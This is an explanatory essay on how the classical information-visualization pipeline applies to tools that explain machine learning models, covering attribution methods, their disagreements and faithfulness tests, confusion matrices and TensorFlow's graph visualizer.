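# The information-visualization pipeline applied to tools that explain machine learning models

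## What is the information-visualization pipeline?

Information visualization is the use of interactive computer graphics to help people understand data, especially data with no natural shape in space, such as film catalogues, bank transfers or news stories. The information-visualization pipeline is the field's standard account of how such data become a picture. Stuart Card, Jock Mackinlay and Ben Shneiderman set it out in their 1999 book *Readings in Information Visualization* and called it the reference model. The pipeline turns source data into tables, the tables into arrangements of visual marks, and the marks into a view on a screen. The viewer can intervene at each step.

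The pipeline has stayed in use. In *Lecture 4*, her notes for a course at the University of British Columbia, Munzner (2007) called its underlying scheme of data types, marks and visual properties the "closest thing to central dogma we've got". Molina León, Valentim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Measuring Interactive Visualization Abilities*, still start from the pipeline when they describe what an interactive visualization is. Tools that explain machine learning models also use charts, networks and maps of points, so the pipeline is an obvious way to describe them. But it was designed for a different kind of subject, so we need to check whether each stage fits.

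### From source data to a view

FilmFinder, an early system for choosing a film, shows all the stages at a small scale. It drew each film as a coloured point, with the year on the horizontal axis and a measure of quality on the vertical axis. Sliders and buttons beside the plot removed films that did not match the user's wishes. *The Structure of the Information Visualization Design Space* (Card and Mackinlay, 1997), a forerunner of the full model, includes FilmFinder as an example.

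The first stage is data transformation, which cleans, filters, summarises or reshapes the source data into tables. Source data can be almost anything, from a spreadsheet to the text of a novel. Card and Mackinlay describe the target as a "cases by variables" array, with a row for each case and a column for each variable, and note that the conversion may lose information. Heer and Agrawala's *Software Design Patterns for Information Visualization* (2006) describes a row as a single record and a column as a field with a name and a data type. A network can be stored as two tables, one listing the nodes and the other listing the links, with columns that identify the node at either end.

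Card and Mackinlay concluded that for text and other specialised kinds of data, this transformation stage can matter as much as the visualization that follows. Themescapes, for example, a system that mapped news stories, first turned each story into a long list of numbers based on its words. It then compared the lists and used multidimensional scaling, a method that places similar items close together, to give every story a position on a plane. The height of a surface over the plane showed how often each theme occurred. The transformation created these positions and heights, which were not in the original text.

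Columns come in three types. Nominal values, such as film genres, can only be the same or different. Ordered values, such as small, medium and large, have a sequence, and quantitative values allow arithmetic. The type depends on the task as well as the data. Munzner gives the example of four temperatures, 17, 25, −4 and 28.6. They are quantitative for someone looking for anomalies in the local weather, ordered for someone classifying showers as hot, warm or cold, and nominal for someone making toast who only needs to distinguish burned from not burned.

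The second stage, visual mapping, turns table rows into marks and table values into visible properties such as position and colour. The result is a visual structure, which in FilmFinder is a set of coloured points with coordinates. The third stage, view transformation, changes which part of that structure is on the screen or how it appears, without changing the data. Zooming and panning are the most common view transformations, but others deliberately distort the picture. The Hyperbolic Browser, a viewer for large trees, enlarged the branch at the centre and shrank the rest towards the rim. This works only as long as the reader can still make out the tree's structure.

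User controls can act on any of the three steps. When a FilmFinder user moved a slider, the set of films in the table changed, so the slider acted on the data transformation. A menu that replaced quality with running time on the vertical axis would act on the visual mapping. Zooming in on the 1970s acted on the view. These controls can all feel alike to users, and Molina León and colleagues observe that users often don't clearly distinguish the visualization from its interface. The difference still matters when a pattern disappears, because a control may have removed it from the data or only moved it off the screen.

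In the late 1990s, Ed Chi, a computer scientist then at the University of Minnesota, developed a closely related account called the data state model. It has four states: the value (the raw data), the analytical abstraction (a processed form of the data), the visualization abstraction (a form ready for drawing) and the view (the picture). A transformation links each state to the next. To map a website, for instance, a program might start from the pages (value), extract the network of links between them (analytical abstraction), reduce the network to a tree (visualization abstraction) and draw the tree (view). The model also includes operations that stay within one state, such as filtering a network to get a smaller one.

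The two models' labels do not match exactly, since Chi used "visual mapping transformation" for the last step, which produces the view. But the steps come in the same order, and Heer and Agrawala treat both models as versions of a single software design. That design separates the data, the visual structure and the display, so one data set can feed several visualizations, and one visualization can appear in several windows. Heer and Agrawala found the design in a range of working systems, including Polaris, which became the commercial product Tableau.

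### Marks and visual channels

The vocabulary of the visual mapping goes back to *Semiology of Graphics* (1967), by the French cartographer Jacques Bertin. A mark is a basic geometric object (a point, a line or an area), and Card and Mackinlay add surfaces and volumes. A visual channel is a property of a mark that can carry a data value. Bertin's channels include position, size, grey level, colour, texture, orientation and shape. Card and Mackinlay also count connection (a line joining two marks) and enclosure (one mark drawn inside another), so their scheme covers node-link diagrams and nested boxes as well as scatterplots.

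How well a channel conveys data depends on the type of data. In 1986 Mackinlay, who was trying to automate chart design, ranked the channels separately for each type. In his ranking, which Munzner reproduces, position comes first for all three types. Length is second for quantitative data but well down the list for nominal data. Hue is second for nominal data, since most people can tell red from blue at a glance. Few could say how much more red is than blue, and hue ranks below length, angle and area for quantitative data.

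Mackinlay also proposed two criteria for a good mapping. A picture is expressive if it shows all the facts in the data and only those facts. It is more effective than another picture if people perceive the same information in it more readily. A chart can fail to be expressive by adding information or by leaving it out. If the length of a bar shows which country a car comes from, readers will take length as an amount and see a ranking of countries that isn't in the data. If every record is a dot on a single line, records with the same value land on top of each other, and the chart hides some of them.

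Card and Mackinlay's central requirement is that readers can invert the mapping, meaning they can work back from the picture to the data. This can be hard even with familiar designs. A treemap shows the files on a disk as nested rectangles whose areas represent file sizes, but two files of the same size may appear as a square and a thin strip, so readers have to ignore shape to compare them. In many tree and network drawings, nodes are positioned only to keep them apart, so a reader who takes closeness to mean similarity sees a relationship that the drawing doesn't encode.

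### Splitting the visual mapping in two

Mackinlay's criteria compare a picture with the table it was made from, but they do not cover what the reader wants to find out. *Design-Specific Transforms In Visualization* (Wu and Chang, 2024) breaks the visual mapping into parts so that the model can include the reader's question.

In a charting library such as Vega-Lite, the user picks a type of mark and assigns columns to channels. A pie chart's specification is most like a scatterplot's, since the two differ only in the mark and the channels, but the computations have little in common. The library draws a scatterplot directly from the rows, while for a pie chart it has to add up the values in each group, divide by the total and work out where each wedge begins. In the reference model, all these calculations belong to visual mapping, the same step that includes choosing colours.

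Wu and Chang separate the two jobs. Let D be the data table. A design-specific transformation f computes whatever a particular kind of chart needs and produces a prepared table P. An encoding e then turns P into the visual abstraction V, a list of marks ready for the computer to draw:

P = f(D), and V = e(P) = e(f(D)).

The encoding e only makes one mark for each row of P and converts values to positions, lengths or colours by linear scaling. Everything else is part of f, including computing totals, laying out stacked bars and applying a logarithmic scale. Under this division, pie charts and proportional stacked bars have almost the same f and differ in whether e draws wedges or rectangles.

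The reader's task is expressed as a query q(D), a calculation on the original table whose result the reader wants. The reader sees only the picture, V, and has to get the answer from it by some mixture of looking and mental arithmetic. The first step in Wu and Chang's test is to check whether the answer can be computed from P at all. The encoding adds no information, so if q(D) cannot be computed from P even with unlimited computation, no reader can get it from the chart.

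An example table has a group column a, a number column b, and three rows: (A, 2), (A, 3) and (B, 5). The task is to count the rows in each group. The correct answer is two for A and one for B.

| Chart | What f does | Prepared table P | Can P give the number of rows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | Leaves D as it is | (A, 2), (A, 3), (B, 5) | Yes: two for A, one for B |
| Bar chart of sums | Adds up b within each group | (A, 5), (B, 5) | No |
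| Pie chart | Adds up b, then divides by the total | (A, 50%), (B, 50%) | No |

The bar chart shows two bars of equal height. A different table with two rows, (A, 5) and (B, 5), would produce the same bars, and so would one in which A had five rows of 1. These tables have different numbers of rows but the same P, so the number of rows can't be recovered from P, even with better colours, a larger screen or a more skilful reader. In general, a chart fails the test for a query q whenever f turns two tables with different answers to q into the same P.

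Passing the test is a weaker result, because the test sets an upper limit on what a reader could learn but doesn't show how much of it a real reader gets. For example, if the original table held (A, 2) twice, P for the scatterplot would keep both rows, but their points would overlap exactly on the screen and the reader would count one.

The same notation distinguishes lossy transformations, like the sum above, which destroy the answer a reader is looking for, from adverse transformations, which keep the answer but make it harder to find. Stacking bars is adverse for someone comparing two upper segments, because the segments no longer share a baseline. Wu and Chang point out that either kind of transformation can cause errors in a user study, and that a study comparing a bar chart with a pie chart changes both f and e, so its result cannot be attributed to one of them alone.

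They also conjecture that there is "no free lunch", meaning that for any task, either the computer or the person has to do the calculation. To find A's share of the total, a reader of the pie chart looks at one wedge, while a reader of the bar chart has to add 5 and 5, then divide A's 5 by the result. The bar chart is better for reading the amounts themselves, which the pie chart does not show unless the total is also printed. The scatterplot is at one end of the range, because it can be used to answer nearly any question but leaves all the work to the reader. Wu and Chang report that the *New York Times* stopped using scatterplots because its readers found them too difficult.

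The proposal rests on argument and worked examples, without a new experiment, and Wu and Chang concede a weakness: people do not read charts the way a database runs a query. An experienced reader can judge the slope of a cloud of points by eye, without the arithmetic of fitting a line, so the length of a calculation is a poor guide to how hard it is for a person. Readers also seldom have a question precise enough to write as q(D). The negative half of the test still holds despite both objections, because it depends only on what f has discarded. It applies directly to pictures of machine learning models, many of which are drawn from averages over thousands of cases.

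### A model is a function

A machine learning model, for these purposes, is a function whose behaviour comes from examples. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, write it as

o = f(x, θ),

where x is the input, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and o is the output. (This f is the model itself and has no connection with the f that prepares a chart.) In a program that sorts photographs, x is the grid of pixels and o is a list of probabilities, one for each category. Each element of the input, here a pixel, is an input feature.

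Most of the models that people build explanatory tools for are neural networks. A network consists of many small units, also known as neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1, and its non-linear function replaces negative sums with zero. For inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the activation is 1. For inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and the activation is 0. The weights are part of the model and were the same in both cases, but the activation changed because it also depends on the input.

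Units are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, each hidden layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, and the last layer's activations are the output. Modern networks have very many units and weights, and the weights have no labels.

Training sets the weights. The computer feeds the network a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. An optimisation procedure then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats over many batches, usually going through the whole collection of examples several times. Each configuration of the weights during training is a model state, and a tool may need to compare dozens of them. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs, normally with the weights held fixed.

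Many tools that help people examine machine learning models belong to visual analytics, a field that combines automatic computation with interactive visualization and human judgement. The field has its own process models.

The pipeline's first step is the difficult one for machine learning models, because much of the data has to be generated. FilmFinder plotted films that were already in a database. A model's weights are also stored as numbers, which a program can copy straight into a table. But its activations, outputs and errors do not exist until someone chooses inputs and runs the model, and different inputs give different data. Some of the most useful data come from running the model in a way its designers never intended, such as with part of the input blanked out.

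A model is also not a single type of data, as *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Siyu Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out. (The chart model above is by Eugene Wu.) Designers choose a visualization technique to suit a type of data, such as a table, a text or a network. A model has a network-like structure, performance that can be summarized in a few numbers, and inputs and outputs that form a table with many columns. Existing tools turn one or another of these aspects into data before drawing it, sometimes without their makers mentioning the step. The paper makes the step explicit by putting "model listeners", which capture signals from the model, in front of the pipeline, and it argues that the classical stages can then do the rest. Whether those stages work unchanged when the source is a function instead of data needs to be tested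 against actual tools.

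## How does a model become data that can be drawn?

The model listeners of Wu and colleagues capture signals. A second step, quantification, turns these signals into data of a definite type, such as a single number, a table with many columns, a network or a time series. The data then enter the classical pipeline.

A listener is software, or sometimes hardware, inside the machine learning system that captures evidence. The framework lists seven kinds of evidence it can capture. The examples here are for a program that sorts photographs.

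| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Input data | The photographs |
| Training configuration | Settings chosen before training, such as the number of examples in a batch |
| Model structure | The layers and the links between them |
| Learnable parameters | The weights |
| Transient state | The activations that one photograph produces |
| Dynamics | The change in the weights or errors from one round of training to the next |
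| Output results | The probability of each category |

Listening is usually passive, recording the model without disturbing it. For example, a program might save a network's activations while the network classifies a photograph. Active listening changes something to bring out behaviour that would not otherwise occur, for example by covering part of the photograph with a grey patch and recording the new output. The analyst must decide what to change and by how much, so the data depend partly on those decisions.

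Wu and colleagues separate quantification from the pipeline's own data transformation by purpose. Quantification is semantic, since it computes something meaningful about the model, such as an error rate, while data transformation is visual, since it prepares data for drawing. They call the difference subtle, and the same arithmetic can count as either. Accuracy, for example, is a standard quantification, but a spreadsheet can also compute it by averaging a column in which 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

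### From signals to scores

The simplest measures of a model compare its outputs with the correct answers. Suppose a program screens 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, and labels every one of them healthy. Its accuracy is 95%, but its recall, the share of tumours it found, is zero. Both numbers are correct, but a chart that shows only accuracy will give a very different impression from one that shows both. A reader can't tell from either number why the program labelled a particular scan healthy.

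Attribution methods produce data that can be drawn by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the mathematics of these methods, most of which use gradients, perturbation, Shapley values or local surrogate models.

The gradient for input feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. A program can compute the gradients for all the features in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training, so the method takes little computation. But the output may be flat near the current input, and the gradient is then zero even if a larger change in the feature would greatly change the output.

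A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, the products add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for an all-zero input, but in most other models they don't. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from a chosen reference input, or baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. The resulting scores do add up to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the actual input.

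Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. The basic version, occlusion, replaces one feature or patch with a reference value and takes the drop in output as its score:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

Replacing part of an input and measuring the change in output requires no access to the model's internals. The replacement could be zero, a blur, an average or a value taken from another example. A photograph with a grey square in the middle may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the drop in output partly reflects how unusual the image is.

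Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are input features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The program starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. With d features, the score is

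φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation uses up to 2ᵈ sets, more than a million for 20 features, so programs such as KernelSHAP work from a sample.

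A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single input. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, switches off random groups of features, runs the original model on each altered input and fits a linear model to the results. Altered inputs closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores. They equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every combination of features and uses one particular choice of weights.

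### One prediction, several bar charts

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

This is a single neural-network unit with both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −1 added to the sum. Its output is positive only when the inputs total more than 1. The output is 0.5 for the input (1, 0.5) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

Near (1, 0.5), a small increase in either input raises the output by the amount of the increase, so both gradients are 1. Gradient times input gives 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂.

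Removing x₁ leaves (0, 0.5), whose total is below 1, so the output falls from 0.5 to 0. Removing x₂ leaves (1, 0), and the output again falls to 0. Each input gets a score of 0.5.

With two inputs, the Shapley values average over only two orders of adding them. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0, then rises to 0.5 when x₂ is added. If x₂ is added first, the same rise comes when x₁ is added. Each input's contributions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25.

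Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). The output is constant for the first two-thirds of the line and both gradients are 1 for the rest, so each average gradient is 1/3. Multiplying these averages by the inputs gives attributions of 1/3 and 1/6.

| Quantification | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
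| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The bar charts differ even though every row uses the same model and input and the arithmetic is correct. In two of the charts x₁ looks twice as important as x₂, and in the other two they look equal. If each chart scales its axis to its own tallest bar, removal and Shapley values produce identical pictures, although one set of scores is double the other.

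The scores from a local surrogate depend on which samples it is fitted to and how they are weighted. Fitting a linear model to the four on-off combinations of the inputs, with equal weights, gives both inputs a score of 0.25. The scores rise to 1/3 if the combination with both inputs on has weight 4, those with one on have weight 2 each, and the one with both off has weight 1. Sampling only tiny changes around (1, 0.5) gives both inputs a score of 1, the same as the gradients.

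The baseline matters just as much. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0 and 0.5, because x₁ equals its baseline value and the whole difference is attributed to x₂. With (0.5, 0.5), they are 0.5 and 0. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example using the product x₁x₂ and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". In their view, when two methods rest on different assumptions, a disagreement between them reflects those assumptions and is not evidence about the model.

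The product also shows how much information quantification can discard. At (1, 0.5) it equals 0.5, and it is zero if either input is zero, so its removal scores and Shapley values match those of f. But if x₁ falls to 0.5, the output of f is 0 and the product is 0.25. Wu and Chang's test for charts applies here too. These scores are the same for two models that behave differently, so a reader can't use them to work out what a change smaller than removal would do.

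### Evidence that the scores can mislead

Designers often draw attributions for images as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on the trained model. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after.

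The randomisation destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed. Maps of plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, hardly changed. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

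After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, the shape of the bird was still visible in the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps, largely because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When they ignored the signs of the scores, these maps remained similar to those from the trained network, but when they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Taking absolute values therefore hid most of the difference between a trained network and a random one, even though it looks like a visual step rather than a semantic one because it lets the designer use a single colour scale.

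*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned how general the failures were. It used images with more than one object and trained separate models to label different objects. In this setting, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So whether the method passes can depend on the task and data. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong, and researchers generally have no correct map to compare it with.

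Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, the scores from LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across large patches. Across individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001.

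On a table of criminal-justice records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but there was little agreement between the two pairs. The worked example shows the same split, with plain gradients scoring x₁ and x₂ equally, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both make x₁ twice as important as x₂. Two methods may therefore agree only because they share a formula.

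In an online study, Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Testing faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

One way to choose between methods is to test whether their scores predict how the output changes when the input changes. The Deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and records how quickly the output falls. The Insertion test starts with an image made only of replacement values, restores the original pixels in the same order, and records how quickly the output rises.

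In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the Deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and found that the ranking depended on whether they replaced deleted pixels with zeros, averages, blurs or noise. They proved that the replacement affects the ranking even in a linear model, where feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output. Setting the feature to zero removes wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input puts the features in the best order. Adding noise to the feature changes the output in proportion to wᵢ, so the plain gradient does best.

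Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. The standard replacements that removed information better also made the images less like the training data. Picard and colleagues improved this trade-off by designing a replacement for each model.

The 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Gradients don't meet the first requirement because they describe much smaller changes than the ones people care about, and perturbation methods don't meet the second because they alter inputs in ways that weren't part of the model's training. The remedy is to train models with parts of their input masked, but this doesn't help someone whose finished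 model was trained differently.

Another option is to construct cases where the right answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance through interventions and checks attribution methods against the result. However, the right answer still depends on the choice of intervention.

Recent measurements on real models show only modest agreement between attribution scores and causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores, which estimate Shapley values, with the effect of directly changing each of 116 learned features, patterns inside a model found by a sparse autoencoder. For importance, the correlation was 0.26 in the linear version of the experiment and 0.28 in the version with a small neural network. For direction, meaning whether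 a feature pushed the output up or down, the linear version gave −0.05, no better than chance. A chart that colours positive bars blue and negative bars red would emphasise direction, the part of these scores that failed the test.

The tests can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* by rewriting eight criteria in a common form. Two of the criteria, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, apply to an explanation that names a few important features. Comprehensiveness is high if removing those features lowers the output, and sufficiency is good if keeping only those features preserves it. In the worked example, the explanation "x₁ mattered" does as well as possible on comprehensiveness, because removing x₁ takes the output from 0.5 to 0, but it fails on sufficiency, because keeping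 only x₁ also gives 0.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is defective. The requirement "accurately represents the model" is incomplete until someone specifies which claim about the model the explanation expresses, and the two questions about x₁ concern different claims. The choice between the tests should depend on what the explanation is for.

American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.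 But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Scoring each factor by removing it alone would fix this notice but would fail for some others. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which rule lenders should use.

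### Can the old pipeline take over after quantification?

Wu and colleagues are right that the classical pipeline also works for drawing model explanations. The scores in the worked example form a table with one row for each input feature and one column of numbers. Bars on a common baseline suit that table for the same reasons they suit sales figures, and sorting and filtering it require no new theory.

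Mackinlay's criteria for a good mapping compare a picture with the table of data it shows. For a heat map, they cover whether a reader can recover the scores from the colours, but not whether the reader can get from the scores back to the model. For example, guided backpropagation can produce a heat map for a randomised network that shows every score accurately and is easy to read, but the map will still mislead anyone who uses it to debug the network.

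One reasonable reply is that ordinary data are also measured and derived. FilmFinder's measure of quality was somebody's judgement, Themescapes computed the positions of its news stories, and a consumer price index depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket. A chart can show such data correctly and still misinform, but nobody takes that as a reason to give up the pipeline. On this view, a bad attribution is just bad data, and the remedy is better measurement.

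When Shapley values and removal scores disagree, each may be a perfect calculation of a different quantity. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong about the temperature, and a better instrument can settle the matter. The problem is not unique to models. Price indices have some of this trouble too, but a reader can look up which goods an index covers, while bar charts of attributions often leave out the baseline used to compute the scores.

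Attribution scores also imply a simple theory of the model, in which the output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. In the worked example, the Shapley values imply that the output is 0.25 if x₁ is present plus 0.25 if x₂ is present. This is correct when both inputs are present or neither is, but when only one is present, the sum is 0.25 and the model's output is 0. No pair of scores can get all four cases right, because the output is nonzero only when both inputs are present, and a sum of separate contributions can't express that.

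*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) concludes from problems like these that researchers should treat an explanation as a simplified model inferred from evidence, and should report its assumptions, its errors and any rival explanations that fit equally well. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm can accept this, since they would still need evidence to single that algorithm out. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper reports a similar effect in a language model with random weights, where a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations with some success.

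Even a score that matches the model can mislead a reader who takes it as a fact about the world. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature but also picks up some heat from the room, and another measures only the room. A good model for detecting fever will subtract the room reading, giving it a large weight even though room temperature has nothing to do with who has a fever. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such inputs suppressor variables and reports that many popular attribution methods give them importance. The score is faithful because the model uses the room reading, but a doctor who sees a tall bar labelled "room temperature" might conclude that warm rooms cause fever.

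An analyst can rerun a model on almost any input, which is an advantage over most sources of data. The analyst can also apply the same attribution method to networks with random weights, and 20 of these are enough for a basic statistical test. In the worked example, two extra runs, at (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), are enough to show that the Shapley bars predict the wrong output when either input is missing. A designer could use the same pipeline to draw those predictions beside the real outputs.

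## How do visual mapping and view interaction work in model tools?

The classical pipeline works well for a model tool when the data are already close to a table. One example is the confusion matrix, a grid that compares a classifier's answers with the correct ones. *Neo* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2021) calls it the "go-to" visualization for evaluating classifiers.

### A confusion matrix of cats and dogs

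Suppose a program sorts 100 photographs, 90 of cats and 10 of dogs, and gets 88 of the cats and 5 of the dogs right. A model listener records each prediction in a table with 100 rows and two columns, the actual class and the predicted class. The data transformation then counts the rows for each combination of classes.

| Actual class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88 | 2 | 90 |
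| Dog | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The visual mapping draws a cell for each combination of actual and predicted class. The actual class sets the cell's row, the predicted class sets its column, and the count sets its colour. Correct predictions fall on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and make up 93% of all predictions, which is the model's accuracy.

If the colour scale runs from white at 0 to dark blue at 88, the cell for correctly classified cats is dark blue and the other three are almost white. The cell for missed dogs has about 6% of the full colour, so a reader who glances at the picture learns mostly that there were many cats.

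Dividing each row by its total turns the cat row into 98% and 2%, and the dog row into 50% and 50%. On a scale from 0 to 100%, both dog cells are now medium blue, and they clearly show that the program misses half the dogs. The diagonal shows the recall for each class. Dividing each column by its total would show precision instead. For dogs, this is the share of the program's "dog" answers that were right, which is 5 out of 7, or 71%.

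Every version uses the same predictions and gives larger numbers darker colours. In Wu and Chang's notation, the versions share the encoding e but differ in f, which prepares the table. Each version also has a weakness. Colouring the counts is adverse for a reader who wants to know how often the model is right about dogs, because they have to divide 5 by 10. Dividing by row totals is lossy for a reader who wants the overall accuracy. The two diagonal percentages average 74%, and the reader can't get from them to 93% without knowing that there were nine times as many cats as dogs. The reader also can't tell that the 50% comes from only ten photographs, so one more correct dog would have raised it to 60%.

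Neo, an interactive confusion matrix from Apple, lets the user switch between these versions. Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners at Apple before designing it, and 11 said it was important to see other measures beside the matrix. Neo therefore adds columns for measures such as precision, recall and the number of cases in each class. It also shows a cell's count when the user points at the cell.

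Görtler and colleagues also point out that mistakes get harder to see as a model improves, because more cases fall on the diagonal. Neo can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale, which would make the missed dogs the darkest cell in the example. But that cell would look just as dark if the program had made the same 5 mistakes in a million photographs.

Some interactions with the matrix change the data as well. Classes can form a hierarchy; oranges and lemons, for example, are both citrus fruit. If a user collapses the two into one class, Neo recomputes the matrix, and an orange that the program classified as a lemon now counts as correct. Collapsing classes acts on the data transformation, as FilmFinder's sliders did. Neo records such choices in a written specification, which it updates when the user clicks on the matrix. The user can also edit the specification directly, and Neo then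 redraws the matrix. A colleague who receives the specification can check whether the colours show counts or shares and which classes the user has collapsed.

### Thousands of operations in one diagram

TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, represents a model as a dataflow graph. The nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the links are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. TensorFlow already stores this graph, so a tool can copy it into a table of nodes and a table of links without computing any scores.

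Model graphs are difficult to visualize because they have so many nodes. According to the white paper *TensorFlow* (2016), the graph for training an image classifier similar to Google's Inception has more than 36,000. Even small models produce tangled graphs, because a single line of code that creates a set of weights can add separate operations for setting their starting values, assigning them and reading them, and another line adds an operation that logs them.

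*Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow* (Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) describes the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer, which simplifies a model's graph before drawing it. The tool first removes constants and logging operations from the main layout. Each connects to only one other operation, so removing it leaves every path between the remaining nodes intact.

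The tool then groups operations by name. Programmers can give operations names that work like folder paths. The guide to *TensorBoard*, the TensorFlow program that contains the visualizer, gives the example of three operations called hidden/alpha, hidden/weights and hidden/biases. The diagram at first shows one box labelled "hidden", and double-clicking it reveals the three operations inside. The tool also merges all the links between two groups into one. This reduces crossings and lets the tool lay out each group separately, so opening one box does not rearrange the whole diagram.

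A few nodes still connect to nearly everything. An operation that saves the model to disk, for example, links to every layer that has weights. The visualizer moves such nodes to an area at the side and replaces their long links with small icons beside the nodes they connect to. The main area then resembles the diagram a researcher might sketch on a whiteboard, in which images enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and produce a prediction at the other. Users can move a node back to the main area.

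Most of this work is data transformation. The visual mapping is conventional, with boxes for operations, solid arrows for data and dotted lines for operations that must wait for others. By default, colour shows which groups have identical internal structure, so two layers of the same design appear in the same colour. The user can switch the colours to show which processor runs each operation.

The grouping relies on names that have no effect on the computation. Two programmers could build the same network and get different diagrams because one named the parts more carefully. In a talk about the tool, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues reported that many users kept renaming nodes until the picture matched their own idea of the model, especially when they wanted to share it. Renaming makes the diagram better for communication but weaker as a check, since the diagram then partly reflects what the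 programmer already believed. The colours that mark identical structure are more independent of those beliefs because they depend on the operations and the links between them. If two layers that should be copies have different colours, either the code or the programmer's understanding of it is wrong.

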